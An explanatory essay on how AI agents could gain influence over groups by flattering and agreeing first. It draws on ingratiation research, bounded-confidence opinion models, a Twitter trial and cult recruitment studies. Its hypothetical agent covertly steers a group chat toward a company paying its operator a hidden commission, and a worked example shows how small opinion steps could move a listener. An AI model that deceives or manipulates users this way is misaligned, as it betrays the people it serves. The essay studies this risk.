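# How AI Systems Can Gain Influence by Agreeing: Affirmation, Rapport and Trust in Conversations With Several Participants

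## What does it mean to gain influence by agreeing?

People who want to influence someone often use an agreement strategy, which means affirming, validating or befriending the person first so that they are easier to influence later. Social psychologists have studied this behaviour in humans since the 1960s. It is now relevant to AI too, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to agree with their users and have begun to take part in group conversations.

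Suppose five people are planning a one-day conference in a group chat, helped by an AI agent (a language model that can also act, for example by searching for prices and making bookings). In the first week, the treasurer proposes a small hall to keep costs down, and the agent replies that this is sensible. An hour later, the programme organiser asks for a large hall to attract sponsors, and the agent calls that a strong idea too. It praises a third member's poster, backs a fourth member's doubts about the date and thanks the fifth for keeping everyone on schedule. In the second week, the group must choose between two ticketing companies. Two members favour one, two favour the other, and the fifth is undecided. The agent recommends the company that pays a commission to the agent's operator, which none of the members knows about. The undecided member writes that the agent has been right about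 everything so far, the two who preferred the other company drop their objection, and the group signs.

### Earning trust and using it

The case has two stages, and anyone who claims that the agent gained influence by agreeing needs evidence for both.

While the agent is earning trust, its agreement has to make the members like it more, or be more willing to rely on it, than they would if it were less agreeable. They might have trusted it anyway, because it found prices quickly or because they trust software in general. So it should be compared with an equally helpful agent that told the treasurer and the organiser that their plans conflicted.

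An agent gains influence by agreeing only if the extra trust changes a decision. If the agent showed that the company it recommended was also cheaper, the undecided member may have been persuaded by that argument and not by the earlier praise. Better evidence would be that people accept the same recommendation, in the same words, more often when the agent has previously agreed with them. A study that measures only how much people like an agreeable assistant can show that agreeing earns goodwill, but not that the goodwill changes decisions.

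### Ingratiation and related terms

Psychologists call the trust-earning behaviour ingratiation, which means trying to be liked by a particular person, usually to gain something. Research on it largely goes back to a 1964 book by the psychologist Edward Jones. He defined it as social behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target" (quoted in Tulips, 1977, *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*). Jones recognised that this was too broad, since most people want to be liked, so he reserved the word for attempts that go beyond everyday expectations. People in conversation usually protect one another's dignity by unspoken agreement. An ingratiator appears to do the same while pursuing a benefit outside the conversation, much as the planning agent's praise passes for courtesy.

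Jones described three main forms:

- flattery, which he called other-enhancement;
- opinion conformity, which consists in voicing the other person's opinions or values;
- self-presentation, or presenting oneself so as to appear attractive or worthy of reward.

Roos Vonk's later encyclopaedia entry, *Ingratiation*, adds doing favours, paying close attention and talking about things one has in common. The planning agent flattered the member who drew the poster and used opinion conformity on the question of the hall. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports that opinion conformity is also the form researchers most often study in language models. A teaching text from JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes people who ingratiate themselves by agreeing on the important issues and disagreeing on minor ones to avoid suspicion. A simple count of agreements could therefore miss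 more skilled ingratiators.

Rapport is a feeling of mutual liking, attention and ease between participants. Ingratiation can produce it, but so can honest interest. Conformity, as distinct from opinion conformity, means moving one's stated or real view towards the view that others in a group express. The two members who dropped their objection in the second week conformed in this sense, whereas the agent used opinion conformity as a tactic in the first week.

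Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Measured rates vary widely. Social sycophancy affirms a person's self-image and conduct rather than their factual claims. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes it as excessive preservation of a user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a public. A political group that placed thousands of AI agents in neighbourhood chats before an election would be running an influence operation, whereas a single agent in one planning chat is not one.

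### Three kinds of agreement that look alike

The transcript of the first week does not reveal why the agent agreed. At least three explanations fit the same words.

The agreement may have been warranted, because the treasurer was right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts agreement with a correct claim as genuine. Agreement is sycophantic if, for example, a model accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5 but answers 6 to a neutral question. Planning decisions rarely have an answer that can be checked this way. Atwell and colleagues argue that in such cases a person's opinion is itself evidence, and a rational adviser should shift somewhat on hearing it. The treasurer has seen the accounts and the agent perhaps has not. A model may also give way because it is unsure, and some apparent flattery is uncertainty of this kind. *It's Not Always Sycophancy*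 (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all the models tested gave way to a user's objection more often when their own answers had varied from one attempt to the next.

The agreement may instead be a by-product of training. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then usually apply preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. In a common version, people compare or rate sample answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If the raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, training on these scores can make the chatbot favour agreement too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that without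 constraints, a system trained this way likely has an incentive to win approval by any means possible.

An agent can agree out of habit, without considering what its agreement might lead to. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces how a user's stated opinion enters a model's processing early and biases the answer the model then retrieves. An agent that agreed for this reason would have praised the small hall just as warmly if there had been no ticketing decision to come.

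The agreement may instead be instrumental, meaning that the agent agreed in the first week because this made the second week easier. Instrumental agreement depends on the later aim, so the pattern of praise should change if the commission is removed. The aim could come from an operator's instructions, from the model's own planning, or from training alone. When a reward model scores each reply separately, praise is rewarded immediately. When training rewards the result of a whole conversation, such as a signed contract, a model can learn to praise first and recommend later without anyone having asked for it. Carroll and colleagues make the general point with systems that recommend videos or posts, which cannot make a user addicted in a single step, though a capable one that optimises over many steps could try.

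The explanations can also combine. The planning agent's operator might have added only an instruction to recommend one ticketing company, and relied on the model's ordinary sycophancy to gain the group's trust. The agreement in the first week would then be only habit, but the group would be no better off. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need experiments that vary the later stakes or examine the model's internal activity, because reading the chat more closely will not distinguish them.

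### Strategy without conscious intent

Even humans often ingratiate themselves without realizing it, although the word "strategy" suggests that they know what they are doing. Jones thought that people can often convince themselves that they are not ingratiating. Vonk's entry *Ingratiation* distinguishes ingratiation from simple kindness by its motive, yet describes many instances as unconscious. In these cases, the flatterer feels that the two of them get on well, the target enjoys the praise, and neither has much reason to examine the flatterer's motive. The same entry also describes deliberate ingratiation, as when an ambitious employee acts servile for years in order to take a superior's post.

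For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues propose a notion of intent that makes no claim about consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents. They review several ways of applying it. Ashton's, which borrows from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The planning agent had alternatives, could read the group's replies and stood to gain at least on its operator's behalf. Foresight is harder to establish because a language model's expectations about the world are hard to inspect. Another approach is to check whether the system adapts its behaviour. If the agent dropped its praise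 and turned blunt in a group that trusts blunt advisers, that would be evidence of intent.

In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe human sycophancy as deliberate and AI sycophancy as a product of training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. This is a fair account of a model's habit of agreeing, but the contrast is too sharp. People can flatter without noticing, and an operator's instructions, or training on outcomes, can steer a model's agreement towards a goal.

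### How far intent matters to manipulation

Whether the agent manipulated the group depends partly on the definition of manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Their definition of manipulative AI outputs does not require intent, although they also quote an older definition, by the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, which begins with influencing someone "intentionally and covertly".

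Other definitions do include purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) refers to deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

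The planning agent plausibly meets all of these definitions when it has a secret commission and its praise serves that commission. If it instead had no commission, agreed from habit and recommended a company it rated well, the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* would no longer fit, because the agent would have no hidden objective. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues might still fit, since trusting whoever agrees with us is a mental shortcut and the agent gave two members a false picture of how well their plans fitted together.

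Carroll and colleagues set out four axes of manipulation rather than a single definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They argue that a definition without intent would count a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out actions. Including intent requires measuring it, and researchers do not agree on how. Covertness is also difficult to apply here, because all five members could see the agent's praise and only its purpose was hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two very closely.

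European law puts less weight on intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban covers manipulative techniques that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The ban can apply even if the provider meant no harm, unless the result was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate preventive measures. It applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a poor ticketing contract would probably not be harmful enough.

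The agent's intent therefore changes little about what happened to the five members' decision. It matters more for assigning blame and for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that agrees from habit will probably keep agreeing whatever is at stake, while one that agrees for a purpose may change tactics once agreement stops working.

### What a third participant adds

A multiparty setting is a conversation or network with at least three participants, human or AI, in which some see what is said to others. Du and colleagues note that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders, who may endorse or ridicule the flattery, whereas a chatbot typically flatters one user in private. In a group chat, other participants can see the chatbot's flattery too.

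Flattery is less likely to win over the people who watch it than the person being flattered. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main and six supplementary studies, with 4,612 participants, on how observers judge leaders who grant favours to flatterers. Observers often saw such leaders as naive and less competent, and thought their organisations less fair. The undecided member who deferred to the agent could lose standing with the others in the same way. However, the flatterers in these studies were human and had an obvious interest in pleasing the boss, and people may not look for such an interest in software.

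A group also contains rival views. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a test that measures, among other things, whether a model affirms the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. In separate private chats, a model can support both parties to a quarrel without either knowing. In the planning chat, the treasurer and the organiser can each read what the agent told the other. To avoid being caught supporting both, the agent would have to choose a side, keep its agreement vague, or send its support in private messages.

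People who risk exposure may change how they ingratiate themselves rather than stop. Tulips recounts a 1969 experiment by Stires and Jones in which participants depended on an interviewer for a well-paid position. Those who believed the interviewer knew of his power over them presented themselves more modestly than those who believed he did not. Tulips interprets this to mean that people use subtler methods when the danger of detection is greater. An agent with an aim might likewise praise less openly in front of an audience while trying just as hard to influence people.

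An agent can also gain influence by agreeing with people in a group. Supporting one member in front of the rest can look like an extra vote for that member's view. If four of five members have already split evenly, the agent needs only the fifth member's trust to sway the decision.

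## Why might agreement succeed where argument fails?

The planning agent could have opened by arguing for its ticketing company. Good arguments often change minds, but a listener can dispute them, wonder who benefits, or stop paying attention because the conclusion is too far from what they already believe. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why agreeing first might avoid these reactions. Most of these theories are decades older than chatbots, and they differ on when agreement should work and what should make it fail.

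### Liking and reciprocity

Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist, made liking one of the main principles of persuasion in his 1984 book *Influence*. People say yes more readily to someone they like, and they tend to like those who resemble them and pay them compliments. An agent can do both through opinion conformity and flattery. If liking explains the agent's success, it should hardly matter what the agent agreed about. Praise for a member's poster should make that member more willing to take the agent's advice on ticketing.

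Reciprocity, another of Cialdini's principles, is the feeling that one ought to return a favour. The member whose doubts about the date the agent supported may feel that it is their turn to give way. This predicts a narrower effect than liking does, because one concession returns the favour, and people can make it while still thinking the proposal is poor. The feeling also fades. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Jerry Burger and colleagues, people were less inclined to return a small favour after a week than after a few minutes. An agent that relied on reciprocity would therefore have to make its request soon after giving its support.

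### Balance theory

In the 1940s the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people want their likes and dislikes to fit together. His balance theory considers two people and something they both have views on. The three links form a triangle. Each link is positive or negative, and the triangle is balanced if the product of the signs is positive. Agreeing with a friend is balanced, and so is disagreeing with someone you dislike.

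The theory covers both stages of an agreement strategy. When the treasurer and the agent both favour the small hall, the triangle balances if the treasurer likes the agent, so agreement should produce liking. If the agent later recommends a company that the treasurer has doubts about, two links are positive and one is negative, which is uncomfortable. The treasurer can restore balance by warming to the company, but also by cooling towards the agent or deciding that it does not mean its recommendation.

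Heider's signs do not determine which link will change, but a natural guess is that the weakest one will. If so, an agent that has earned some goodwill should be able to shift opinions on matters people care little about, such as a choice between two similar ticketing companies, but should lose that goodwill if it challenges a conviction.

### Credit for conforming

In groups, early agreement may also give a member freedom to disagree later. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, tried to explain why leaders seem to follow their group's norms closely and yet can change them. He proposed that they conform first and change the norms later. A newcomer who does what the group expects, and is good at the group's work, builds up favourable impressions that Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit. This credit lets the member depart from the group's expectations later, but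 doing so uses it up. Someone who runs out of credit faces pressure to leave, or the others stop regarding them as a member.

The theory attaches several conditions that matter for an AI agent:

- Competence earns credit as well as conformity. In a group that exists to get a task done, it counts for more than being well liked, so the planning agent should gain more from finding prices quickly than from its praise.
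- Credit comes from meeting expectations that the group shares. Backing the treasurer against the organiser does not obviously meet one.
- A member with high status loses less credit for a given deviation than a marginal member does. This favours waiting until one's standing is high before dissenting.
- A leader who violates the expectations attached to the leader's own role can lose credit quickly, especially if members doubt that the leader sincerely wants to belong.

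The last condition is awkward for the planning agent because its role is to give impartial help. If the members learned about the commission, they would see it as a breach of that role rather than a tolerable eccentricity.

Hollander also cautioned that having plenty of credit does not guarantee influence. Credit lets someone dissent without punishment, but the group may listen politely and then do something else. His paper presents a theory and no new experiment, so it cannot show how often credit leads a group to change its decisions.

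### Persuasion that nobody notices

In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and draw on this knowledge whenever they think somebody is trying. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. For example, a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment on her taste until she realises that he gives it to everybody. People do not always resist a tactic they recognise, since they may find it fair, but they do start to manage how they respond.

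Agreement about a hall is harder to recognise as persuasion than an argument for a ticketing company. If this is why agreement works, its effect should shrink or reverse when the members find out about the commission.

Researchers could separate this explanation from liking by telling half the members about the commission after the first week, then measuring how much everyone likes the agent and how often they follow its advice. If the informed members still like the agent but stop following its advice, their earlier lack of suspicion mattered more than their liking for it.

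### A model in which people heed only nearby opinions

Another explanation is that people may ignore opinions that are too far from their own, whoever voices them. Mathematicians and physicists who study how opinions spread call this bounded confidence. If so, an agent that starts close to a person's view would at least be listened to.

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, gave it a simple form. Everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1. When someone with opinion x hears an opinion y, the rule is:

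x ← x + μ(y − x) if |y − x| < ε, and otherwise x does not change.

The number ε is the largest gap the person will tolerate, and μ is the share of that gap they close when they do listen. Deffuant and colleagues suggest that people may not bother to discuss distant opinions because of a lack of understanding, conflicts of interest or social pressure. In their simulations, randomly chosen pairs meet and both partners shift their opinions. A large ε brings the whole population to one average opinion, while a small ε leaves roughly 1/(2ε) separate clusters that no longer influence one another. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (2026) uses the rule as the baseline for a new model of opinions on networks.

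To apply the model to the planning chat, let 0 mean complete confidence in one ticketing company and 1 mean complete confidence in the other, which pays the commission. The undecided member starts at 0.50, with μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.2. The agent's goal is to bring this member to 0.90, and unlike the people in the original model, it never changes its aim in response to what others say.

If the agent argues for 0.90 from the start, the gap between it and the member, who is at 0.50, is 0.40. This is twice what the member tolerates, so the member's opinion doesn't change however often the agent repeats itself. The agent could instead agree with the member at 0.50 first, then move its stated opinion by 0.05 a round.

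| Round | Agent's stated opinion | Gap when the member hears it | Member's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.085 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.110 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.127 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.653 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.147 | 0.697 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.153 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.790 |

After eight rounds, the agent has reached 0.90 and the member is at about 0.79. If the agent stays there, the member keeps moving toward 0.90.

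The agent must take small steps, though. Each round the member closes 30% of the gap, and then the agent's next step, s, widens it again. The gap grows towards s/μ, the size at which these two effects cancel. With steps of 0.05 that is about 0.167, which is under 0.2. To keep the member following over any distance, the agent's step must be at most με, which is 0.06 here, because the gap then never reaches ε. Over a distance this short, a step of 0.07 also works, because the agent arrives before the gap has grown too wide. With a step of 0.08 it loses the member in the fourth round, at about 0.62.

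The agent must move more slowly still when the other members agree with one another. In the model from *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), each person moves to the average of all the opinions within range, including their own. If four members all stand at 0.50, the agent's opinion is only one of the five being averaged, and the largest safe step falls to 0.04. A second agent that made the same statements would raise it to about 0.067.

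The example also assumes the agent is willing to misstate its view. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2015) study a strategic agent that can profess any opinion to listeners who assume it is sincere. They mention a possible moral constraint that would limit the agent to professing opinions close to its true one. If the planning agent really held 0.90 and could profess only opinions within 0.2 of that, the lowest it could profess would be 0.70, and the member at 0.50 would never start listening.

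None of this is evidence that agreement works on people, because the whole advantage comes from the cut-off at ε, which is an assumption. Without it, the agent that argued for 0.90 from the beginning would have moved the member to 0.88 after eight rounds, further than the agent that began by agreeing.

Models without a cut-off are at least as old, and they fit some conversations between language models well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents discuss an invented person's character for 20 rounds. Agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed a plain weighted average of one another's opinions almost perfectly, while those running on Mistral Large fitted it much less well. However, the researchers told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own earlier opinions, so some averaging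 was to be expected. The result is weak evidence of how people treat opinions they find outlandish.

### When others can see the exchange

Now suppose that two more members, at 0.20 and 0.80, read everything the agent writes to the undecided member and respond by the same rule. For simplicity, the three do not influence one another, although Solomon Asch's conformity experiments suggest that real group members would.

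The member at 0.20 ignores the agent throughout, because even its opening agreement at 0.50 is too far away. The member at 0.80 begins to listen in the third round, when the agent says 0.65. The agent at first weakens this member's support, pulling them down to about 0.74, before bringing them back up to 0.82. By the end, the member at 0.20 has not moved, but the other two favour the agent's company, which is enough if the group decides by majority.

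No single statement can reach all three members, because the member at 0.20 listens only to opinions below 0.40 and the member at 0.80 only to opinions above 0.60. To agree with both of these members, the agent would have to make two incompatible statements in a chat that they both read. In general, one position can reach two people only if their opinions are less than 2ε apart.

The rule does not penalize such contradictions, because the people in it judge each message separately and never consider whether the speaker is sincere. Real readers care about sincerity, and the psychological theories suggest how they would react. In Heider's theory, the member at 0.20 now has a friend who sides with the opposition. In Friestad and Wright's theory, agreeing with two incompatible views exposes the agreement as a tactic.

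The agent can affirm everyone more easily on matters where their opinions do not conflict. It can praise one member's poster and another's timekeeping without contradicting itself, and if Cialdini is right that people are more easily persuaded by those they like, such praise may be enough to gain influence.

Campaigns aimed at a whole group are also hard to plan. Hegselmann and colleagues gave their strategic agent ten rounds to bring as many listeners as possible into a target range of opinions. Finding the best sequence of statements was extremely difficult even with very few listeners, and random exploration almost never found a good one. This gives some reason to doubt that an AI system would find an effective group campaign by trial and error, though a language model that has already learned a lot about people would not be searching at random.

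### A trial on Twitter

Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020), in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, tried a similar sequence on real people. Their subjects were 1,336 Twitter users who had posted anti-immigration phrases and who agreed to follow one of three accounts, not knowing it was automated. One account stayed silent as a control. The second argued for immigration in a daily post for three months. The third posted against immigration in the first month, expressed uncertainty in the second and argued for immigration in the third, a method the researchers call pacing and leading. Both active accounts also "liked" posts by a randomly chosen half of their followers. The researchers then counted how often the subjects' own posts contained the word "illegals".

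In the second month, followers who received both the gradual shift and the likes used the word less than those in the other three treatment groups. Yang and colleagues do not report that they used it less than followers of the silent account, who were the control group. Without likes, the gradual shift led followers to use the word more than the control group did in the second and third months. The arguing account's followers, by contrast, used the word more when it liked their posts. By the third month, arguing without likes was as effective at reducing use of the word as the gradual shift with likes. In a final month, when all the accounts were silent, the four treatment groups no longer differed, and all of them used the word more than the control group did.

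These results weakly support the idea that agreement needs personal warmth to work. Stated agreement alone did not help, and neither did friendly attention from an account that kept arguing. But the researchers tried each method with only one account, and a word count is a rough measure of opinion. They also point out that the moderate messages of the second month might have worked without the month of agreement before them. The experiment could not rule this out, because no group received the moderate messages alone.

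The worked example does not fit these results well either. In the bounded-confidence model, an arguer may fail to move someone but cannot drive them further away, whereas some of these subjects appear to have moved away from the position being argued for.

### The rival prediction: agreement entrenches

Agreement might also make people harder to persuade. If the agent approves of a member's doubts about a company, the member has gained a supporter and may hold those doubts more firmly afterwards. The agent would then have won goodwill but made its own task harder.

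The worked example cannot show this because μ and ε stay fixed. Hegselmann and Krause describe a variant in which positions harden. Suppose someone keeps hearing the same opinion but gives it less weight each time. If the weights fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the person still slowly reaches that opinion. If they fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the person stops halfway. Influence can therefore succeed even as positions harden, depending on how fast they harden.

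Tolerance could shrink too. In the model in *How can extremism prevail?* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002), conversations change people's uncertainty as well as their opinions. If the agent's agreement makes the undecided member surer, and surer people tolerate smaller gaps, then the member's tolerance, ε, falls. If a week of agreement halves ε to 0.1, the largest safe step drops to 0.03. An agent that moves 0.05 a round then stops influencing the member in the third round, when the member's opinion is at about 0.54.

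The Twitter trial offers slight evidence that agreement may entrench people's views. During the first month, while the third account was still agreeing with its followers, those who received no likes used the word "illegals" more than the arguing account's followers who received none. This comparison does not show whether agreement had encouraged the first group or argument had restrained the second.

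Entrenchment and influence can also occur together if they concern different subjects. If the agent praises the small hall, the treasurer may become more attached to it and also more willing to take the agent's word on ticketing. An experiment would have to measure the treasurer's views on both subjects to detect both effects.

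## Did cults win recruits through warmth and agreement?

The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in 1954. In the 1970s it expected young Americans and Europeans to give up their careers, sell flowers in the street and marry someone they had only just met. Before asking for any of this, its members, whom the press called Moonies, surrounded newcomers with affection. Sociologists, many of whom prefer the term "new religious movement" to "cult", counted how many newcomers joined. Most did not join despite the affection, and those who did had usually made friends among the members first.

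### Friends first, beliefs later

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group on the American West Coast that the two researchers observed from early 1962 to mid-1963. The group, whose name they disguised, was the Unification Church's first American branch. From the histories of 21 converts, they derived seven conditions for conversion. Before meeting the group, the person has long felt a tension, tends to see problems in religious terms, and is searching for religious answers. The person then meets the group at a turning point in life, forms an emotional bond with a member, has no close outside ties that discourage joining, and spends time with members every day. The first six conditions produce someone who professes the belief, and the seventh, daily contact, turns that person into an active worker for the group.

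Converts grew attached to the group's members before they believed its doctrine, when they still found it doubtful or even "way out". Lester, a graduate student, had put his life in the hands of the group's missionary, Miss Lee, weeks before he could reconcile her teaching with his intellect. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Heider's balance theory predicts this, but the bounded-confidence model does not, at least with a fixed tolerance, because people who began so far from the group's opinions would have ignored them.

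The recruiters also hid how much their beliefs differed from those of the people they approached. Their main method was to attend other groups' religious meetings while posing as fellow seekers, which is a form of opinion conformity. At one retreat, a young housewife felt a powerful love for Lester, by then a member, before they had spoken. He took her to the beach afterwards, and only then told her that the Messiah was already on earth.

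However, the fullest life histories in the study belong to people who joined before the observation began, so their accounts of what came first depend partly on memory.

### Love bombing

By the 1970s the church recruited more systematically. Lofland returned to the subject in a 1977 article, which relied largely on other observers' reports and described five stages:

- Picking up: members gave lifts to hitchhikers or staffed tables on campuses, and invited people to dinner. They played down or denied any religious purpose.
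- Hooking: at dinner, one member stayed at the guest's side, asked about their interests and praised them. A lecture offered ideas that few people would dispute, such as sharing and working for the good of humanity, and left Moon out.
- Encapsulating: guests who accepted a further invitation went to a weekend camp in the country. Lectures, songs and games filled the day, and the lectures introduced the doctrine step by step.
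- Loving: members hugged, complimented and attended to the guests throughout, a practice known as love bombing.
- Committing: guests who stayed on gradually took up the work of members, such as selling goods in the street.

Members learned love bombing as a technique. The New York Review of Books, in a review of a memoir by former member Chris Edwards, lists the technique's elements as flattery, a constant loving smile and a gaze aimed two inches behind the other person's eyes. The sociologist Eileen Barker attended workshops as an observer. In Liverpool she was told that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

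*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, takes both stories from the book. It also takes from it the more troubling figure that 18% of the American members admitted they had not realised they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined.

The hosts offered more warmth than agreement. They could keep to subjects on which nobody disagreed, so they did not need to endorse a guest's opinions.

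### How many joined and stayed

Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that about 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Sexton gives the book's figures as 10% who joined for more than a week and 4% who were full-time members two years later.

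The psychiatrist Marc Galanter did a similar study of 104 potential converts in the United States at about the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers.

The rate is much lower if it includes everyone who visited a centre. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 of them were still in the movement two years later.

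Some of Barker's critics reply that 4% is a remarkably high recruitment rate for one weekend, given how much the church demanded. We cannot tell from the figures whether love bombing produced that rate, because all the guests received it. Love bombing would account for most of the recruits if only 1% of guests would have joined after a polite weekend without flattery, but for almost none if nearly 4% would have. Finding out would have required a second set of workshops with the same lectures and cooler hosts, and nobody ran one.

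Barker could compare people who joined with people who did not. She had questionnaires from 224 British members and 217 workshop attenders, according to British Religion in Numbers, as well as a control group from outside the movement. Members were mostly middle-class people in their twenties, and two-thirds were men. They were no less educated than others and not unusually suggestible, and many came from happy families. They differed most from the rest in their answers about their ideals before they met the church, when they tended to say they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

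Psychiatric surveys found more signs of psychological trouble. For *The "Moonies"* (1979), Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues gave 237 members a questionnaire. The members scored below a matched group on well-being and reported much more distress before their conversion than after it. But they described their earlier lives after converting, and may have learned to see those lives as unhappy.

The message may also have persuaded people. Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that the church's religious teaching drew a considerable number of recruits and may have helped attract most of them. Someone who wanted a purpose and heard a detailed account of God's plan for history might have joined even if the teachers had been less friendly.

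### Do friendships bring people in?

In 1980 Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge used records from a Mormon mission in Washington State to compare recruitment through friends and relatives with door-to-door recruitment. About one in a thousand contacts led to a conversion when missionaries knocked on doors, compared with about half when they met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

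Mormon members also had instructions to make friends before they talked about religion. According to *Networks and Religion* (2014), a guide that Stark and Bainbridge examined told members to play down or avoid the subject while the friendship formed and to mention only later that they were Mormons. This was a planned agreement strategy, although the friendships may have been sincere.

The gap between the two rates overstates the effect of friendship. Members presumably invited friends who already seemed interested, and a person who agrees to meet missionaries has shown more interest than one who answers the front door. Some of the 50% would have converted without being befriended over a long period.

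Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on another group, the American branch of the Nichiren Shoshu Buddhist movement. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a participant, and they sampled 504 testimonies from its newspaper. In 82% of the 330 testimonies that gave enough detail, friends or relatives had recruited the member.

Snow and Phillips rejected most of the other conditions. Only 22% of these converts had been looking for religious answers, and many had noticed no serious problems until the movement taught them to see some. One man recalled thinking he was "pretty cool" and discovering only through chanting how many problems he had. Snow and Phillips argue that conversion changes how people describe their past, so a convert's memory of earlier unhappiness is weak evidence that unhappiness led to the conversion.

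Their test supported two conditions, emotional bonds and intensive contact with members, and they considered conversion highly improbable without them. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* and singled out the same two conditions.

Yet the newspaper printed testimonies only from people who joined. Even if 82% of converts had a friend or relative in the movement, we can't tell how much such ties helped recruitment without knowing how many people who had them never converted.

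A UFO cult also appears to contradict the rule. The sociologists Robert Balch and David Taylor reported in 1978 that its recruits almost never made close friends in the group before joining. Snow and Phillips answer that these people had not really converted, since they already held the cult's general outlook. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to disprove.

### Many members around one newcomer

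A workshop was an unusual multiparty setting because many people who agreed with one another affirmed a single guest. Unlike the planning agent, the hosts had no rival views to reconcile. They were almost always present, so the guest had little chance to compare doubts with another newcomer.

Nichiren Shoshu drew newcomers in through group meetings and a personal relationship with one member. At the discussion meetings, members gave newcomers reasons to start chanting. Afterwards one member, usually the one who had recruited the newcomer, became responsible for visiting them at home, answering their questions and introducing them to others. The movement warned its members that a newcomer who lost this connection was likely to drift away.

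Ties to people outside the group could keep someone from joining. Lofland and Stark describe a newly married student who was close to converting, while his wife tried to believe and could not. One night he came to a prayer meeting in tears and said he would have nothing more to do with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. His marriage led him to leave months before it changed that belief. Galanter's workshop study is consistent with this, since those who joined felt less close to outsiders than those who stayed for some days and then left.

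Conversion does not always require weaker ties to people outside the group. Snow and Phillips found that converts to Nichiren Shoshu often got on better with their families and colleagues after joining, partly because the movement taught them to blame themselves for quarrels. The movement also regarded every friend as a possible recruit. Snow and Phillips suggest that isolation matters more for groups that live communally or have a bad reputation. A person whose friends already belong to the group has little need to give them up.

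### Was it brainwashing?

Worried parents and much of the press believed that the church controlled its recruits' minds. Barker (1986) recounts in *Religious Movements* that this view gained sympathy after November 1978, when Jim Jones and over 900 of his followers in the People's Temple died in Guyana.

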